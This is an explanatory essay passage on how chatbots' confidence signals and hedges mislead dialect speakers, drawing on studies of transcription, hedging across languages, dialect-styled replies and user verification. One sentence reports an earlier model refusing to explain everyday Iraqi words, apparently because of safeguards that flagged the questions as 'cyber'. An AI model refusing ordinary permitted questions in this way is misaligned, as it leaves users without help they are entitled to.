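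Transcription can spoil calibration even if the language model is well calibrated on text. Suppose the speech software transcribes 95% of SAE speakers' questions correctly but only 75% of dialect speakers' questions. The model answers 80% of correctly transcribed questions correctly and 20% of garbled ones, but it states 80% confidence throughout because a garbled question still looks like a question. SAE speakers then get right answers 77% of the time and dialect speakers 65%, so the stated confidence is 3 points too high for SAE speakers and 15 points too high for dialect speakers. Recalibrating the language model on written AAE wouldn't help. The company would have to factor in the speech software's confidence score for each transcript, or show speakers the transcript and ask whether it is right.

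Liang and Wassink asked 215 people about their experience with voice technology between 2023 and 2025. They were mainly African American speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Hispanic and Caribbean speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. Participants could choose several answers to the question of what they do when a system fails to understand them:

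| What people do | Share |
|---|---|
| Repeat what they said | 82.8% |
| Speak louder | 72.9%* |
| Slow down | 71.3%* |
| Do the task by hand | 69.0%* |
| Pronounce words more carefully | 66.7%* |
| Change the words | 59.7%* |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 26.5% |
| Ask someone else to do it | 21.9% |

*Not asked in Atlanta, where 58.1% said that they modify their speech or switch dialect.

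The researchers take "stop using the technology" to mean abandoning it completely. But everyone in the survey had reported using voice technology regularly, so many of them probably meant that they stop just for that occasion.

People most often respond by repeating the question, which works only if something changes the second time. Rufus would have answered a retyped question about the jacket with the same links. A question spoken again sounds slightly different, so the speech software may transcribe it better. If the two replies conflict, the speaker knows that at least one was wrong, but not whether the speech software or the language model caused the error.

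Changing one's way of speaking helps more, but it puts a burden on the speaker. One Gulf Coast participant said of Apple's assistant Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it". It also hides the problem from the company. If people switch to SAE before they ask, the company's records will contain little AAE and few failures with it, and a developer who recalibrates on those records will correct confidence for SAE instead of AAE.

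Just over 81% of participants thought voice technology should understand them at least three-quarters of the time, including 28% who expected it to always understand them. Yet 51% said assistants take their words out of context or do things they didn't intend. Some of these failures are obvious, such as when a phone mishears a name and calls the wrong person, but a misheard question is harder to notice when the assistant answers fluently.

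Many people knew that the systems weren't built for speakers like them and blamed themselves anyway. An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". When a chatbot receives a poor transcript, "I didn't understand you" is accurate, but it may sound like criticism of their speech to someone who has heard it many times. "I may have misheard. Did you ask about the jacket?" expresses the same uncertainty while attributing the fault to the machine.

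The survey describes these communities' experiences, but it had no SAE comparison group, so it doesn't show how much worse those experiences are than SAE speakers'. It also relies on participants' memories. Part of the Atlanta sample came from a conference of Black engineers and the Miami Beach sample came from a university, so the survey may have included few people with limited literacy, for whom voice matters most.

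### What developers publish

The figures a company chooses to release may have little to do with whether its chatbot's answers are reliable. Amazon reported that monthly users of its assistant rose by 149% in a year and interactions by 210%, so the average user had about a quarter more interactions. Some of that increase surely came from people finding the assistant useful. But when a shopper has to ask about a jacket three times, that also counts as three interactions, so worse service to dialect speakers could raise the figure.

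Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests and safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, presents them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Similar safeguards may explain why the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused to explain everyday Iraqi words, since the interface labelled those refusals "cyber". If Anthropic put such questions to both configurations and only Fable refused, the cause would be the safeguards rather than the model's knowledge of the dialect.

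A system card entry useful to dialect speakers would give accuracy, average confidence and the share of wrong answers that carried a warning, with separate figures for SAE and each dialect on the same questions. Developers can collect these numbers far more easily than outsiders because they have the token probabilities that an auditor of Rufus lacked, and they can run thousands of prompts without typing them into a phone.

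## How people rely on answers they cannot check

A well-calibrated warning helps only if it changes what the user does. A chemist who reads that a gram of ethanol contains 8.1 kcal may spot the mistake, and a shopper holding a jacket can check the answer against its label. Someone with neither the knowledge nor a label has to judge the answer by how sure it sounds, so an unreliable confidence signal harms them most.

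A user can go wrong by acting on a wrong answer or by discarding a right one. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, call these errors overreliance and underreliance. A patient overrelies on a chatbot if he follows its wrong advice to stay at home, and underrelies on it if he ignores its correct advice to see a doctor.

### One rule, two results

Suppose two people sell second-hand clothes with missing care labels. Each asks the same chatbot about 100 garments, one writing in SAE and the other in a dialect, and it always replies that the garment can go in the washing machine. If the answer is right, the seller saves $5 on dry-cleaning. If it is wrong, the machine ruins a $20 garment. When an answer has a probability p of being right, washing pays on average if

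5 × p > 20 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above 0.8, so both sellers sensibly wash the garment if the chatbot's confidence is above 80% and pay for dry-cleaning otherwise.

The chatbot gives each seller 70 answers at 90% confidence and 30 at 60%. For the SAE seller, 90% of the first group and 60% of the second are right. For the dialect seller, only 70% of the 90%-confidence answers are right. The last column of the table shows the opposite fault. The chatbot is right as often as it is for the SAE seller, but it gives its 70 better answers only 75% confidence.

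| | SAE seller | Dialect seller, overconfident chatbot | Dialect seller, underconfident chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garments washed | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Wrong answers acted on | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Right answers discarded | 18 | 18 | 81 |
| Gain or loss | +$175 | −$175 | $0 |

The SAE seller and the dialect seller with the overconfident chatbot see the same figures and make the same choices, but the SAE seller gains $175 while the dialect seller loses $175 and would have been better off without the chatbot. A seller with an underconfident chatbot ruins no clothes and so may never notice the problem, but leaves 81 right answers unused and misses out on the $175 that the SAE seller earned.

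If the chatbot lowered its overconfident 90% to an accurate 70%, the dialect seller would dry-clean everything, which would stop the loss but bring no gain. The seller would gain if the chatbot's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the chatbot misreads 25 of the 70 questions and gets 7 of those right, along with 42 of the other 45. If it gave 28% confidence on the misread questions and 93% on the rest, the seller would wash 45 garments, ruin three and gain $150.

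### What readers infer from an explanation

Chat users seldom see a model's confidence as a percentage, so they have to infer it from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). For each question, the researchers recorded the probability a model assigned to its own answer, then had the model explain that answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

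The 122 people who read ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's own confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence was therefore a fairly useful sign of which answers might be wrong, but readers could not get it from the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference a discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' estimates were much further from the true accuracy than the models' confidence was. On the exam questions, readers mostly overestimated how many answers were right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. For GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error was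 0.289, compared with 0.292 for the others.

The choice of questions explains some of this overconfidence. The researchers picked questions from across the range of the models' confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. Readers used to easier questions would have expected more correct answers. But this can't explain why readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so poorly, because the models' own confidence separated them much better on the same questions.

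Readers also trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer. In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text did not improve readers' AUROC, which was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

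Length alone should not mislead AAE speakers more than others, since the older models that explained exam answers wrote explanations of about the same length for both dialects. Those explanations were easier to read when the question was in AAE, but whether that makes a wrong answer more believable is an open question. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) lists simplicity among the features of an answer that its experiments did not study or control for.

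Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to open with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the researchers then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps were narrower.

The readers' own answers to the exam questions did not get more accurate, though. Readers accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model would have been right in 39%. A warning gives people a reason to doubt an answer but doesn't give them the right one. It helps those who have a safe alternative, such as asking the dry-cleaner in the invented example or a pharmacist about medicine.

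The experiments used standard English questions and participants who were native English speakers in the United States, and the results are not broken down by dialect. Choosing hedges by internal confidence would also carry any error in that confidence into the wording. If a model had 90% confidence in answers that were right only 70% of the time, the dialect-speaking seller would still see "I am sure".

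### The same hedge in different languages

People may also interpret the same phrase differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to include a phrase expressing a level of confidence. Native or advanced speakers then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama models' phrases.

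When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, such as "I am 100% sure", its answer was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. It also used strong phrases in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% of its English ones. Together, these rates mean that about 14 in every 100 Mandarin answers were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 5 in English. Part of this gap reflects lower accuracy in Mandarin, where GPT-4o got 76% of the questions right, compared with 81% in English.

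To see how people respond to phrases such as "I think it's...", Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. After each question, they saw only the opening words of a reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They could not judge the answer itself, so their choice depended on the phrase. The researchers left Mandarin out because the models produced too few weak phrases in it.

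They then estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying two rates:

risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on

These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Language | Strong answers that were wrong | Strong answers people relied on | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
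| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The formula assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, which is reasonable when they can't check. The risk in the table is per strongly worded answer, not per question. GPT-4o used strong wording less often in Japanese than in German or Mandarin, and 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak, so the risk per question may differ less between Japanese and English than the risk in the table does.

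The same bilingual people relied on answers with weak phrases more often in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers commonly say "I think" even when they are fairly certain. The many weak phrases in Japanese answers may therefore protect readers less than expected.

Something similar could happen to AAE speakers. Older models used more tentative words when they explained answers to AAE questions, and if those words come with right and wrong answers alike, users may learn to ignore them. This is a guess based on a comparison between languages, whereas dialects of one language share most of their hedging phrases. Answers with no hedge are also risky. Rathi and colleagues point out that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, and models' answers rarely include a statement of confidence unless the prompt asks for one.

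### Suggestions in the user's own variety

A chatbot could try to make its warnings clearer to dialect speakers by writing them in dialect. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested responses to such wording among 498 Black Americans who spoke AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who used Queer slang, which draws heavily on AAE.

Each participant watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a watch. One simulated chatbot offered suggestions in SAE and another in the participant's own variety. Participants could respond to each suggestion with "Use LLM's response" or "I'll figure it out myself", and the share they accepted was the measure of reliance. The suggestions combined a friendly phrase with a moderate hedge, such as "I would say it's", but left out the answer, so participants had to decide whether to rely on the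 hedge without being able to check it.

The table shows the results for the roughly 400 people in each group who recognized that one chatbot was using their variety. The figures in brackets are effect sizes, which are differences measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher with SAE (0.12) | No significant difference (0.08) |
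| Trust | Higher with SAE (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with SAE (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with SAE (0.21) | Lower with SAE (0.25) |
| Sense of a social presence | No significant difference | Higher with slang (0.23) |

According to the abstract, AAE speakers and Queer slang speakers both relied more on the SAE chatbot, but the difference for Queer slang speakers could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The difference for AAE speakers is real but very small. Their stated preference for the SAE chatbot was clearer, with an effect size of 0.44.

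Some participants liked hearing their own dialect, and one said the AAE chatbot "just sounds more fun to interact with". Others found it fake or disrespectful. One wrote, "I don't like the idea of AI using such language", particularly if the programmer wasn't Black.

Better imitation might not remove that objection. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), 228 Black Americans judged passages of AAE by people and by language models. They rated the models' text about as authentic as the people's and did not find it mocking. But those models continued a Black speaker's interview or social media post, whereas the chatbots in the video experiment addressed the participant directly. People may accept that a model can write convincing AAE and still not want it to talk to them that way.

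### Should a chatbot hedge in dialect?

Lower reliance can be good or bad depending on which answers people stop using. Basoah and colleagues' experiment had no right or wrong answers to compare, so it can't show which was the case. If people simply dislike the style, they will probably reject right and wrong answers alike. Suppose AAE speakers accept 60 of 100 answers when the hedge is in SAE but only 55 when it is in AAE, and 62% of the answers are right. The AAE wording then leads them to reject about three more right answers and two more wrong ones.

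Mirroring a user's dialect could also increase reliance if the user finds it friendly. Yazan's team gave some participants a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and others a neutral one with the same facts. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Queer slang speakers felt more social presence from the chatbot that used slang, and those who felt it more strongly tended to rely on that chatbot more, though the correlation was modest (0.26). If dialect wording affects such users the way warmth does, it could cancel the effect of a hedge phrased in dialect.

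Translating a hedge can also change its strength. In preparing the AAE suggestions, Basoah and colleagues asked raters which variety each phrase sounded like. That check doesn't show whether the AAE phrase conveyed the same degree of doubt as the SAE original. A developer would have to test this separately, for example by asking AAE speakers what probability each phrase suggests to them.

Standard wording with an option to switch is a safer default. Sandoval and colleagues also surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations, from customer service to text messages. Most participants preferred either standard English or a choice between standard English and African American English (AAE). They leaned towards standard English in formal settings such as email, and were more open to automatic detection of their dialect in text messages. A chatbot can understand questions in AAE while answering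 in standard English, so this preference does not justify misreading them.

### Who checks the answers

Surveys differ widely on how many people check what a chatbot tells them. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and mostly in technical fields, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), about 90% of users said checking was fully or mostly their responsibility, but only 30% did it regularly and 36% did it rarely or never.

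Records of behaviour avoid the problem of people overstating their good habits. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of the replies, users disputed the answer or asked for support for it. In the rest, users carried on without visible doubt, although some may have checked the answer elsewhere. A small group did much of the questioning. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers.

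Users were only slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation when an answer contained a hedge. If they normally asked 10 times for every 100 answers they accepted, they would have asked roughly 11 times for every 100 hedged answers they accepted. It isn't possible to tell from the logs whether the hedges caused this small increase. Even when a user asks "Are you sure?", a system that made a mistake may repeat it.

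Many answers gave users little else to judge them by. According to Biswas and Lin, about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The program that detected these appeals made many false matches, but even after correction, appeals were around 16 times as common as links.

Yazan's team measured checking more directly, with a browser extension that recorded which websites people visited. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was wrong half the time. Of these participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 did so for none. The researchers paid for right answers and put a search button on the page, so people probably check less in ordinary life.

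Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Their general trust in chatbots mattered much more, and people with high trust were less likely to visit other sites. Pyae found no link between trust and checking, but measured each with a single self-report question. In the browser experiment, trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants also tried to guess which questions were too hard for the chatbot, which made them reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

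Checking didn't always help either. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, but those who consulted more AI tools were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so this is weak evidence about searching for simpler facts. In an older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true. Those who read retrieved passages were more confident than those who read a model's explanation, including when their judgments were wrong.

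Knowing about AI seems to help people resist wrong answers. In the browser experiment, participants who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), students who knew little about how language models work reported higher trust. But in a study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance the most.

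### Readers with little schooling or limited English

Most of these experiments involved confident readers. Two-thirds of the people in the browser experiment had a university degree, and the bilingual participants in the cross-language study reported advanced proficiency in the languages they read. People who struggle to read are likely to have fewer ways to catch an error, and comparing several websites takes them more effort. They may also miss the difference between "it is" and "it may be", and the hedging experiments rely on readers noticing it.

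Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes a study of 30 people with diverse educational backgrounds who used Google and a chatbot for everyday questions about science, health and food. They checked information differently when it came from AI. The study is too small to measure how common these habits are among people with little schooling.

Even a dialect speaker who always checks answers may benefit less from checking. The search systems that Tang and colleagues tested on health questions found the right reply less reliably when the question was in AAE. If an AAE speaker doubts a chatbot's answer and types the same question into a search engine with this weakness, the dialect that caused the chatbot's mistake may also keep the search engine from finding the page that would correct it.
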